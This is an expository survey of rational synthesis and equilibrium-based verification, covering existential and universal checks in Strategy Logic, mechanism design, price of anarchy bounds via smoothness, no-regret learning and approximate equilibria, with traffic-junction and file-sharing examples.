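Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, call the existential version "too optimistic" for many situations. A rational agent may ignore the suggested strategy and follow another that serves it equally well, and sometimes the designer cannot suggest a strategy. They therefore define strong rational synthesis, which later papers call non-cooperative. The algorithm returns a strategy for the system only, and φ must hold in every system-fixed equilibrium that contains that strategy.

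They write both versions in Strategy Logic, a language that extends LTL with statements about strategies. Let y = (y₀, y₁, …, yₖ) be a strategy profile in which y₀ belongs to the system and the others belong to the k agents, and let φᵢ be the goal of agent i. The following formula states that y is a system-fixed equilibrium:

Eq(y) := ⟦z⟧ ⋀ᵢ₌₁ᵏ ( ♭(y₋ᵢ, zᵢ) φᵢ → ♭(y) φᵢ )

The brackets ⟦z⟧ mean "for all strategies z", and the large ∧ means that what follows holds for each agent from 1 to k. The symbol ♭ assigns strategies to players, so ♭(y) φᵢ means that agent i's goal is met when everyone follows y. In ♭(y₋ᵢ, zᵢ), agent i switches to zᵢ and everyone else stays with y. So the formula means that any agent that could reach its goal by switching already reaches it without switching. The count starts at 1 because the system, player 0, never switches.

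The two versions of the problem are then:

Existential: ⟪y₀⟫⟪y₁⟫…⟪yₖ⟫ ♭(y) ( Eq(y) ∧ φ )

Universal: ⟪y₀⟫⟦y₁⟧…⟦yₖ⟧ ♭(y) ( Eq(y) → φ )

The brackets ⟪y₀⟫ mean "there is a strategy y₀". In the existential formula, the designer finds strategies for everyone, which together must form an equilibrium and satisfy φ. In the universal formula, the designer finds only y₀, and φ must hold whenever the agents' responses produce an equilibrium. If no response to y₀ produces an equilibrium, y₀ satisfies this requirement vacuously.

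### File sharing with two users

Kupferman and colleagues use a different file-sharing network to show that the two versions can give opposite answers. The system now stands between two users. At each step user 1 decides whether to upload (u₁) and user 2 does the same (u₂), while the system decides whether each may download (d₁ and d₂). The specification is

φ = G(¬u₁ → X ¬d₂) ∧ G(¬u₂ → X ¬d₁) ∧ G F u₁ ∧ G F u₂,

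where X means "at the next step". The first two parts state that a user may download only if the other uploaded one step earlier. The last two state that both users keep uploading forever, with pauses allowed. User 1's goal is G F d₁, to keep downloading forever, and user 2's is G F d₂.

Suppose the system permits every download the rule allows and suggests tit for tat to both users. Both upload at the first step, so both may download at the second. Each uploads again after seeing the other upload, and this continues forever. Both users reach their goals, so neither can gain by switching strategies. The suggested strategies are therefore an equilibrium in which φ holds, so the existential version has a solution.

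Suppose that neither user ever uploads. Then neither can ever download, so both fail to reach their goals. If user 1 alone starts to upload, user 2 can download, but user 1 still cannot, because user 2 has uploaded nothing. The same is true with the users swapped. Neither user gains by switching alone, so this too is a system-fixed equilibrium, and φ fails in it.

Kupferman and colleagues conclude that the universal version has no solution. They show this for one system strategy, but the reasoning applies to any system that cannot give a user a file nobody has uploaded. Under any such system, a user who uploads alone gets nothing in return.

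The never-upload equilibrium is also plausible, because new file-sharing networks begin with no uploads and a user who sees no files has little reason to upload first. A designer who relied on the existential result would need a way to get both users to start uploading at once.

### A cash machine that meets the universal requirement

The same paper describes a cash machine for which the universal version can be solved. One part of the machine pays out money, and the other can signal a failure. Two customers each want to keep withdrawing money forever. The paying part must never pay without a new request. It must honour every request until there is a failure, and never pay again after that. The second part watches for a customer who makes a request during the other customer's withdrawal, and signals a failure if this happens.

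In Kupferman and colleagues' strategies, the paying part grants requests until a failure, and the checking part signals a failure only when requests overlap. The machine then meets its objectives in every equilibrium between the customers. In the good equilibria, the customers take turns and both get their money.

The system also has bad equilibria. In one, both customers press the button at every step, so their requests overlap and the machine shuts down for good. Neither customer can gain by switching alone, because any press would collide with the other customer's and not pressing yields no money. The machine still meets its objectives, because shutting down after a failure satisfies them.

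The universal requirement is therefore much easier to meet when φ permits a safe way to stop. The file-sharing specification requires users to upload, which the system cannot do for them, whereas the cash machine can satisfy its specification almost unaided. A designer of a self-driving car can similarly choose between "no collision", which allows the car to pull over, and "everyone gets across", which depends on what the other drivers do.

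### Equilibria that nobody would play

A common objection to the universal requirement is that it counts equilibria that no one would ever play, which may lead a designer to reject a good system. Such equilibria arise in at least two ways.

One is a crude description of what people want. In the examples above, each agent either reaches its goal or does not. An agent that cannot reach its goal is indifferent among all its strategies, including disastrous ones. Suppose each driver at the junction has the single goal "I cross first". If both go and collide, neither reaches the goal. If either had waited instead, the other would have crossed first, and the one who waited would still have missed the goal. The collision is therefore an equilibrium, and "no collision" fails the universal check because the model leaves out real drivers' wish to avoid a crash.

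Kupferman and colleagues address this with goals that can be met to different degrees. Each player has a list of LTL formulas and a reward function that assigns an integer to each combination of formulas the run can satisfy. With rewards equal to the payoffs of the original junction game, the collision would no longer be a pure equilibrium outcome. This remedy requires a better account of what people care about, but no new assumption about how they reason.

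Empty threats are the other source. Suppose driver 1 reaches the junction slightly earlier, and driver 2 sees what driver 1 does before choosing. Driver 2 might adopt the strategy "I go whatever happens". Driver 1's best reply is to wait, since going would lead to a collision. Driver 2 then crosses first and receives 2, the highest payoff available, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if driver 1 went anyway, driver 2 would wait, because waiting gives driver 2 a payoff of 1 and a collision gives −10.

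Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point that play could reach, including points the players never expected to reach. Here driver 2 must wait if driver 1 goes, and go if driver 1 waits. Driver 1 can predict this, so driver 1 goes. The claim "driver 1 crosses first" fails the universal check over Nash equilibria but holds in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

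*The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) applies this refinement to the universal version. The system announces its strategy, the other players respond, and φ must hold for every subgame-perfect response. The paper gives an algorithm that decides whether such a strategy exists in games where players move one at a time. In these games every system strategy has at least one subgame-perfect response, so the guarantee can't be vacuous.

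Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so the refined requirement is easier to meet and supports a weaker claim. It assumes that people act in their own interest even after something happens that should not have, and that others rely on them to do so. At the junction, driver 1 must be confident that driver 2 will brake for a car that pulls out. If driver 2 is looking at a phone and goes regardless, driver 1's confidence causes a crash. In safety work, the moments after a surprise often matter most, and people have the least practice at handling them.

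Refinement also leaves many bad equilibria in place. When both drivers choose simultaneously, neither can react to the other, so all three equilibria of the original game are subgame perfect. In the file-sharing network, "never upload" is also subgame perfect. It involves no threat and depends only on users' low expectations of each other. Whatever has happened so far, a user who expects no further uploads from the other gains nothing by uploading.

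### Chance, limited sight and mixed groups

The answer to a synthesis problem also depends on whether players can randomise. Koide, Takata and Seki (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Probabilistic Strategies*, give a game in which a solution exists only if the system randomises. Two people decide in turn whether to continue, and the system succeeds only if both do. If the first stops, the first receives 1/4 and the second 1/3. If the first continues and the second stops, each receives 1/3. If both continue, the system awards 1 to one of them and nothing to the other. If the system's choice is fixed in advance, the person who would get nothing prefers to stop, and the system fails. If the system tosses a fair coin, each person expects 1/2 from continuing, so both continue in the only equilibrium.

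Randomising by other players can have the opposite effect. In another of their games, two people can each leave early with a payoff of 1/2, and the system succeeds if either does. If both stay, the system fails and a third person awards 1 to one of them and nothing to the other. If the third person can't randomise, whoever would get nothing leaves. But if the third person decides by tossing a fair coin, each expects 1/2 from staying, so neither gains by leaving, and the system fails in equilibrium. A designer who leaves randomised behaviour out of the model could therefore certify an unsafe system. A verifier who overlooked the mixed equilibrium in the junction game would make the same mistake. Including randomised behaviour can make the design problem harder, and Koide and colleagues show that no algorithm can solve one variant in which the system's payoff must strictly exceed a threshold.

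*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) extends both versions of rational synthesis to players who observe only part of what happens. For the universal version, its method requires people to be at least as well informed as the system. A designer can meet this requirement by modelling people as if they saw everything, and the resulting system also works for people who see less. For strategies without chance, this is because a player who knows the others' strategies can work out the whole run in advance, so observing more gives them no new way to gain by deviating. Every equilibrium among people who see little is therefore still an equilibrium among people who see everything, and the design already accounts for it.

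Real groups also usually mix cooperative and uncooperative people. Kupferman and Shenwald's *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* combines the two versions in one definition that sorts players by how much influence the designer has over them. The road examples in the table illustrate these categories.

| Kind of player | What the designer may assume | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Follows the assigned strategy | The company's own self-driving cars |
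| Cooperative | Follows a suggested strategy unless switching brings a gain | Drivers who use the company's navigation app |
| Non-cooperative | Plays a part in some equilibrium, without any suggestion | All other drivers |
| Hostile | Wants φ to fail | Someone who is trying to cause a crash |

The designer chooses strategies for the controllable and cooperative players. At least one system-fixed equilibrium must contain these strategies, and φ must hold in every such equilibrium. This is the existential version when all the people are cooperative and the universal version when none are. Earlier definitions of the universal version did not require an equilibrium to exist, and games with simultaneous moves and three or more players may have none, so Kupferman and Shenwald added that requirement. The designer can model a hostile player as a rational player whose goal is ¬φ, so hostile players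 need no special treatment.

Under this definition, a suggestion need not reach both drivers at the junction. Suppose only driver 2 uses the app, which tells driver 2 to wait. The only equilibrium in which driver 2 waits is (Go, Wait), so "driver 1 crosses first" holds in every remaining equilibrium. If driver 1 does not know about the suggestion and also waits, both lose time, but nobody is hurt.

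### Partial and full implementation

Economists faced the same choice decades earlier in mechanism design, the study of how to write the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good outcome. A planner has a rule for which outcomes are best given people's preferences, but only the people know those preferences. Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, first circulated in 1977, sets two conditions for a mechanism to implement such a rule. Every outcome the rule counts as optimal must result from some Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium must produce an optimal outcome. Economists now call this full implementation. Partial implementation requires only that some equilibrium produce a good outcome, so other equilibria may produce bad ones.

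*Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) explains why the partial version guarantees little. Suppose that at least three people all know the relevant facts, and the planner asks each of them to report everything but ignores a single report that contradicts all the others. When all the reports agree, nobody can change the outcome by changing only their own, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth and also for everyone to tell the same lie. For example, if three residents all report that a dangerous junction is safe, none of them can correct the record alone. For this reason, implementation theorists normally require all equilibrium outcomes to be optimal.

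Maskin showed that a rule can meet that standard only if it is monotonic, meaning that an optimal outcome remains optimal when people's preferences change, as long as it does not fall behind any other outcome in anyone's ranking. When preferences change in this way, nobody gains a reason to deviate from an equilibrium that led to the outcome, so it is still an equilibrium outcome, and full implementation requires every equilibrium outcome to be optimal. With three or more people, monotonicity is also sufficient if the rule has "no veto power", meaning that it accepts any outcome that everyone, or everyone but one, ranks highest.

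These conditions exclude some sensible rules, such as "a driver with a patient on board crosses first". Every driver prefers crossing first to crossing second, and crossing second to a collision. Having a patient on board makes the preference stronger but doesn't change the ranking. As Maskin and Sjostrom note, no mechanism can implement a rule that depends on the intensity of preferences alone. The planner needs an option that people in different situations rank differently. If crossing first is worth 4 with a patient and 2 without, and crossing second is worth 1 in either case, a toll of 2 for crossing first would provide such an option, because only a driver with a patient would pay it.

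Economists can implement many more rules if they assume that people play a refined equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that refinements remove bad equilibria but can also remove the good one, and that the planner cannot choose whichever solution concept is convenient. They also warn that some of the mechanisms used to prove the most general theorems rely on very bad outcomes outside equilibrium, such as the destruction of valuable goods. Such a mechanism may pass the universal check and still be dangerous, because people who fail to coordinate on an equilibrium would suffer those outcomes.

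### Removing the other equilibria

If a game has an unsafe equilibrium, the designer can try to change the game. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023) studies a designer who has a fixed budget and can pay players for visiting particular states. Weak implementation requires the payments to produce at least one equilibrium that satisfies φ. Strong implementation also requires every other equilibrium to satisfy φ.

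In one example, two robots travel back and forth between opposite corners of a small grid. Each can pass through either of two middle squares, and both routes take two moves and give the same average payoff of 1/2. Using different squares is an equilibrium, but so is repeatedly meeting in the same square, since neither robot would gain by changing route. A small payment to each robot for using a different square from the other would leave each with a single best route.

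The file-sharing network has a similar remedy if the system keeps its own copies of the files. The system lets both users download as long as both upload at every step. If one user skips an upload, the system blocks that user forever and serves the other from its own copies. If both skip at the same step, it blocks both. Each user can now guarantee endless downloads by always uploading, whatever the other does. Both users therefore reach their goals in every equilibrium. This requires both to upload at every step, so "nobody uploads" is no longer an equilibrium.

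This system would break the rule against downloads without uploads if a user ever skipped an upload, but in equilibrium no user does. The formulas of Kupferman and colleagues permit such a system, because the rule is only part of φ, which has to hold only in equilibrium. Their negative answer is therefore correct only if the rule is a physical limit. Under this remedy, a user who skips one upload by accident also loses access for good, a weakness that economists found in their own mechanisms.

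At the junction, a fine is enough. Suppose that driver 2 must pay 3 points for going, whatever driver 1 does.

| | Driver 2: Go | Driver 2: Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Go** | −10, −13 | 2, 1 |
| **Driver 1: Wait** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If driver 1 goes, driver 2 gets 1 by waiting and −13 by going. If driver 1 waits, driver 2 gets 0 by waiting and −1 by going. Waiting is therefore now a dominant strategy for driver 2. Driver 1's best reply is to go, so (Go, Wait) is the only equilibrium, even counting mixed strategies. It is also the only rationalizable profile, so the drivers no longer need to agree on an equilibrium. Nobody pays the fine in this equilibrium. A reward of 3 for waiting would have the same effect on driver 2's choice, but someone would have to pay it at every encounter.

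The claim that the fine prevents a collision requires only that driver 2 understands the payoffs and acts on them, because no collision can happen while driver 2 waits. The stronger claim that driver 1 crosses first also requires driver 1 to trust driver 2 to wait.

The fine has to be above 2, and further above it if drivers ignore small gains. A fine of 1 leaves all three equilibria in place. In the mixed one, driver 2 still goes with probability 2/13, but driver 1 goes half as often as before, with probability 1/13. The fine changes the behaviour of the driver who doesn't pay it, because driver 1's probability must keep driver 2 indifferent. Collisions fall from 2.4% to 1.2%. With a fine of exactly 2, driver 2 gets 0 either way if driver 1 waits, so (Wait, Go) remains an equilibrium. A theorist could discard it because driver 2 never does better by going than by waiting, and sometimes does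 worse. But Maskin and Sjostrom cite work by Cabrales and Ponti in which an evolutionary process leads players to the wrong equilibrium in mechanisms that depend on this kind of argument.

The effect of the fine also depends on how often the authorities catch drivers. If driver 2 cares only about the expected payoff, a fine of 3 works only if the chance of being caught is above two in three, and a fine of 30 only if it is above one in 15. Both drivers must be able to tell which of them is driver 2, so the authority has to attach the fine to something visible, such as a give-way line on the smaller road. A visitor who does not know about the fine is still playing the original game.

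## Bounds on the worst and the best equilibrium

The existential and universal checks answer yes or no. Algorithmic game theory, a field between computer science and economics, instead measures how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best available outcome. Its measures suit games in which each player i pays a cost Cᵢ(s) under the profile s, such as a travel time or a bill. Write C(s) for the sum of all players' costs. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost, and the price of stability does the same for the best equilibrium:

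price of anarchy = max { C(σ) : σ ∈ NE(G) } / min { C(s) : s any profile }

price of stability = min { C(σ) : σ ∈ NE(G) } / min { C(s) : s any profile }

According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the first measure in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it two years later.

Suppose a game has an equilibrium, and φ is the claim that the total cost is at most r times the minimum. Then φ passes the universal check exactly when the price of anarchy is at most r, and the existential check exactly when the price of stability is at most r. *Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games* (2018) defines both prices for games with simultaneous moves and numerical costs.

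### Sharing the cost of a network

The price of anarchy can be much higher than the price of stability. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues) describes a game in which users who want to connect the same two points choose between two links, and everyone on a link pays an equal share of its cost. Suppose there are 100 users, and the links cost 1 and 100. If all of them choose the cheap link, each pays 0.01 and nobody gains by switching. If all of them choose the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched alone would also pay 1, the full cost of the cheap link, so this is an equilibrium too. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 100. The bad equilibrium doesn't depend on the tie, because if the expensive link cost 99, each user would pay 0.99 and would lose by switching alone.

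Anshelevich and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium of any such network with k users costs at most H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum. For 100 users, that is about 5.2. They assign c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x) to each link that costs c and has x users, and add up these amounts. When one user switches, the sum changes by exactly as much as that user's own bill. If users start from the cheapest network and switch one at a time whenever this saves them money, the sum falls at every step, so the process must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium. The sum was at most H(k) times the minimum cost at the start, and it is never less than the network's actual cost, so this equilibrium costs at most H(k) times the minimum.

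Anshelevich and colleagues recommend the price of stability when a protocol suggests a solution that each user can accept or reject, and the price of anarchy when nothing coordinates the users. An engineer who quotes the figure of 5.2 therefore assumes that the users will receive a suggestion and follow it.

### The smoothness condition

A congestion game consists of a set of resources, such as roads, and players who each choose a combination of them, such as a route. Each extra car on a road makes it slower. Delays are linear if they have the form ax + b, where x is the number of cars on the road and a and b are not negative.

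*On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, 2008) gives a construction whose simplest case has three drivers and six roads. The delay on each road equals the number of cars on it.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1** | A₁, B₁ | A₂, A₃, B₂ |
| **Driver 2** | A₂, B₂ | A₃, A₁, B₃ |
| **Driver 3** | A₃, B₃ | A₁, A₂, B₁ |

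If everyone takes the short route, each driver has two roads to themselves and a delay of 2. The total is 6, the lowest possible, and nobody gains by switching. If everyone takes the long route, each A road carries two cars and each B road carries one, so each driver's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the total is 15. A driver who switched alone to the short route would be the third car on one road and the second on another, and would still have a delay of 5, so this is also an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is therefore 15/6 = 5/2.

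No congestion game with linear delays has a higher price of anarchy, however many roads and drivers it has. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, derives this bound from a condition that he calls smoothness. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two profiles s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

The left side is the sum of each player's cost when that player alone switches from s to their part of s*. The condition limits how much the other players' choices can hurt a player who switches.

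Now let s be an equilibrium and s* the profile with the lowest total cost. Then

C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

The first inequality holds because no player gains by switching alone, and the second is the smoothness condition. If μ is below 1, subtracting μ·C(s) from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*).

For linear delays, the proof needs only the inequality y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², which holds for all whole numbers y and z. Suppose z cars use a road in s and y cars use it in s*. Each of those y drivers, switching alone from s, would find at most z + 1 cars on the road, including their own. If the delay equals the number of cars, their delays there add up to at most y(z + 1), while the total delay on the road is y² in s* and z² in s. Summing over all roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, and the same inequality covers any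 other linear delay. The bound is then (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

Real traffic may do much better than such a bound. In the three-driver game, the short route is faster than the long one unless both other drivers take the long one, when the two are equally fast. A driver with any doubt that both others would take the long route would therefore switch to the short one, and the bad equilibrium would not last. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that the standard examples that attain 5/2 are unstable in this way, and that common learning processes move away from them. In a related model with very many drivers, the worst case for linear delays is 4/3. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate that puts Singapore's price of anarchy below about 1.2. But some bad equilibria are stable, such as the one in which 100 users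 share a link that costs 99.

### When players are not in equilibrium

The smoothness proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to show that no player would gain by switching to sᵢ*. Any other condition that limits this gain gives a similar bound.

Suppose that players accept costs up to 1 + ε times what they could achieve by switching. The same steps give a bound of (1 + ε)λ/(1 − μ(1 + ε)), which for linear delays is 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε). If drivers tolerate excess delay up to ε = 0.1, the total delay is at most 2.89 times the minimum, instead of 2.5 times. This ε is a proportion of a player's cost, whereas the usual epsilon-equilibrium allows a fixed amount. Christodoulou and colleagues show that the bound of 2.89 is exact. They also show that tolerance improves the best case, lowering their upper bound on the price of stability from 1.58 to 1.49.

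The proof also covers players whose choices depend on a common signal. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile at random from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player their part, and no player gains by disobeying. A traffic light at the junction is such a mediator. If it shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal probability, each driver does best to obey, and they never collide. Each expects a payoff of 1.5, compared with 2/13 in the mixed equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires less. It rules out only a gain from committing to one fixed strategy before hearing the mediator's instruction:

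E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every fixed strategy sᵢ′.

This is enough for the smoothness proof, because sᵢ* is a fixed strategy. Taking the expected value at each step gives the same bound, λ/(1 − μ).

Players who learn without regret satisfy a similar condition without a mediator. A player's regret is how much lower their average cost would have been if they had used the best single strategy in every round. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) studies the average outcome when every player's regret tends to zero. Play may never settle, but in a smooth game the long-run average total cost is still at most λ/(1 − μ) times the minimum. For a finite number of rounds, Roughgarden's proof adds the players' combined regret, divided by 1 − μ, to this bound. With linear delays, the average total delay is therefore at most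 2.5 times the minimum plus 1.5 times the combined regret.

Roughgarden also proves that smoothness gives the best possible bound for congestion games as a class. For linear delays, the worst case is 5/2 whether the verifier considers only pure equilibria or everything that no-regret players might do, so the verifier gets the same bound without assuming equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends using this result for AI agents. Engineers would check once that the game is smooth, then deploy agents that learn independently. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that a game about the use of ranking algorithms is also smooth.

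Some guarantees hold even if other players behave arbitrarily. Blum and colleagues describe souvenir sellers in Paris who choose a location each day, and each tourist buys from the first stand on their path. A no-regret seller gets at least half of an equal share of the sales on average, whatever the other sellers do. In some other games, a few players who behave arbitrarily can make the outcome as bad as they like for everyone.

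### Total cost and catastrophic events

A limit on total cost does not necessarily limit how often the event in a safety claim happens. For the two drivers at the junction, suppose each driver's cost is 2 minus their payoff. A collision then costs each driver 12, and the best outcome, in which one driver crosses after the other, has a total cost of 1. In the mixed equilibrium, the expected total cost is 48/13, or about 3.7, and the drivers collide 2.4% of the time. In the earlier no-regret pattern, with one collision in 12 encounters, the average total cost is only about 2.9 because the drivers never both wait. But they collide more than three times as often, so ranking the two patterns by total cost would favor the more dangerous one.

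High crash costs also undermine the smoothness condition. Let s be (Wait, Go) and s* be (Go, Wait). If driver 1 alone switches to Go, the cars collide and driver 1 has a cost of 12. If driver 2 alone switches to Wait, neither car crosses and driver 2 has a cost of 2. These costs sum to 14 and both original profiles have a total cost of 1, so smoothness requires λ + μ to be at least 14. The method's best bound is then about 13.5, although the worst Nash equilibrium has only 3.7 times the minimum cost. The bound grows without limit as the cost of a crash rises. Roughgarden gives a similar example in which players build a network and all have infinite cost if it is disconnected. Combining choices from two good profiles may disconnect the network, so the game isn't smooth for any finite λ and μ.

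The choice of objective also matters in milder cases. Suppose players choose among n parallel links and the designer cares about the load on the busiest link instead of the total. Blum and colleagues show that the maximum load under no-regret play can then exceed the optimum by a factor that grows at least as fast as √n, which is worse than the price of anarchy for the same game. Adding up costs also assumes that different people's losses have a common scale. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, point out that this assumption generally needs justification and derive bounds that don't require it.

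A ratio can also look reassuring because of how the engineer counts costs. Adding 10 to each driver's cost at the junction, to cover the rest of the journey, lowers the price of anarchy from 3.7 to 1.13, although nobody drives differently. Piliouras and colleagues show that the bound of 5/2 is similarly sensitive. Suppose a machine takes one second for its first task and two for each later one, because it must cool down in between. The delay for x tasks is 2x − 1, which is positive whenever anyone uses the machine, but the constant is negative. If the model allows such delays, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

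### Averages and the first encounter

The no-regret condition also bounds the collision rate directly. A driver without regret earned at least as much over many encounters as always waiting would have earned. Waiting would have changed the driver's payoff from −10 to 1 in each collision, a gain of 11, and from 2 to 0 in each encounter where the driver crossed first, a loss of 2. The driver must therefore have crossed first at least 5.5 times for every collision. The same is true of the other driver, so there are at least 11 safe encounters for each collision, and the pattern with one collision in 12 encounters is the worst that drivers without regret can produce. If each driver has an average regret of R, the limit rises from 1/12 to (1 + R)/12.

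This universal guarantee concerns the accident itself and doesn't require the drivers to reach an equilibrium, but it does require low regret, which some plausible ways of learning don't achieve. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a large population of drivers who choose between two equally good roads. The price of anarchy is 1, so every equilibrium is optimal. The drivers use a standard learning rule that gradually shifts them away from the slower road. But they all respond at once, and if there are enough of them, nearly everyone switches from one road to the other and back again. The average delay approaches twice the minimum, and the drivers' regret stays high. Slowing the learning over time eventually restores the guarantee, but possibly only after a very long period of congestion.

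The bounds exclude very little before anyone has had time to learn. Suppose ten drivers can each choose any of ten roads, each driver's delay equals the number of cars on their road, and all ten pick the same road in the hope that it will be empty. The total delay is 100 instead of 10, four times the average that the bound of 5/2 allows. At the junction, two drivers who collide at their first meeting each have a regret of 11, because waiting would have earned 1 instead of −10. The limit on the collision rate is then (1 + 11)/12 = 1, which permits a collision every time. If they take turns without incident for the next 999 encounters, neither has any regret and the collision rate is only 1 in 1,000, but the specification G ¬crash still failed in the first round.

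## What approximate equilibria add

If driver 1 could gain even a thousandth of a point by changing strategy, the profile is not a Nash equilibrium and the universal check does not cover it. But real drivers forgo much larger gains, and an engineer's estimates of their payoffs may be wrong by far more than a thousandth of a point. A verifier can allow for both problems by checking approximate equilibria as well as exact ones.

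### Replies that are good enough

A strategy is an epsilon-best response to the other players' strategies if no alternative would give the player more than ε extra. An epsilon-equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is an epsilon-best response:

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′) − ε for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′.

Write NE(G, ε) for the set of these profiles. NE(G, 0) is the set of exact equilibria, and raising ε can only add profiles.

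Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, made early use of approximate equilibria to study cartels, which keep prices up by holding output down. In the model, firms choose how much to produce in each of a fixed number of periods. Firms that optimise exactly have no reason to hold back in the last period, so they have none in the period before, and so on back to the first. But if firms are content to get close to their best replies, Radner found equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any given number of periods, provided the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms. If there are many firms compared with the lifetime, all the approximate equilibria stay close to ordinary competition.

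In a long game, even a small ε can allow a crash if it limits the average gain per period. Take the two drivers from the previous section who collide at their first meeting and then take turns at the next 999. Each could have gained 11 points by waiting the first time, which averages 0.011 points per meeting, so a 0.011-equilibrium can include a guaranteed collision at the first meeting. If ε limits the gain in each meeting separately, the same collision requires an ε of 11. A verifier who wants to rule out a single early crash should use this per-meeting limit.

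ε has the same units as the payoffs, so it means little without their scale. Work on algorithms often rescales payoffs first. *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling* (2013), for example, puts them between 0 and 1. Payoffs at the junction range from −10 to 2, so an ε of 0.1 in the rescaled game equals 1.2 points in the original.

Approximate equilibria are useful only when the model includes chance or represents how much people care about each outcome. If each player instead has an LTL goal that a run either achieves or misses, and players use only pure strategies, then the most a player can gain by switching strategies is either 0 or 1. Any ε below 1 therefore leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, and an ε of 1 makes every strategy profile an equilibrium.

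### A stricter universal check and a looser existential one

NE(G, ε) grows with ε. This makes the universal check harder to pass, because the property must hold in every profile in the set, and the existential check easier, because the property must hold in only one.

At the junction, suppose driver 1 goes with probability p and driver 2 with probability q. Waiting earns driver 1 an expected 13q − 2 more than going, so driver 1 would gain p(13q − 2) by always waiting. In an epsilon-equilibrium this gain is at most ε, and so is the corresponding gain for driver 2:

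p(13q − 2) ≤ ε and q(13p − 2) ≤ ε.

Let p be the smaller of the two probabilities. The first inequality limits the collision probability pq to (ε + 2p)/13. Since p² is at most pq, this implies p(13p − 2) ≤ ε, which limits p. Collisions are therefore most likely when both drivers go with the same probability and p(13p − 2) = ε. For ε = 0.1 this gives p ≈ 0.194, and the drivers collide about 3.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% in the worst exact equilibrium.

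| ε | Pure profiles in the set | Highest collision probability, mixed strategies included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (Go, Wait) and (Wait, Go) | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | (Go, Wait) and (Wait, Go) | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | (Go, Wait) and (Wait, Go) | 8.3% |
| 2 | (Wait, Wait) as well | 22.7% |
| 11 | all four | 100% |

The claim "collision probability at most 5%" passes the universal check for ε up to about 0.2 and fails beyond that.

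Allowing approximate equilibria makes the existential check easier to pass. Suppose a designer wants an equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy and collide less than 2% of the time. The only exact equilibrium in which they use the same strategy is the mixed one, and its collision rate is 2.4%, so the check fails. With ε = 0.2 it passes, because both drivers can go with probability 0.136, which gives a collision rate of 1.9%. Each driver would do slightly better by going more often, and the designer has to assume that neither will. An existential result that needs a positive ε supports a safety claim less strongly than an exact one, because it relies on people following the suggested strategy even though they have a small reason not to.

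### Errors in the payoffs

The strongest reason to check approximate equilibria is that nobody knows the payoffs exactly. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues point out in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) that small changes to the payoffs can add or remove equilibria. A check of every exact equilibrium in a slightly wrong model can therefore miss one that real people would play.

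Let u be the true payoffs and û the payoffs in the model, and suppose that they differ by at most δ for every player in every pure profile. They then differ by at most δ in mixed profiles too, since expected payoffs are weighted averages. If σ is an equilibrium of the true game, then for every player i and every alternative σᵢ′,

ûᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ) − δ ≥ uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′) − δ ≥ ûᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′) − 2δ.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that σ is an equilibrium of the true game. So σ is a 2δ-equilibrium of the model. If φ holds in every 2δ-equilibrium of the model, it therefore holds in every equilibrium of the true game, and the verifier doesn't need to know the true payoffs. The same steps show that every ε-equilibrium of the true game is a (2δ + ε)-equilibrium of the model, so checking φ in all of the latter also covers people who tolerate a loss of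 up to ε.

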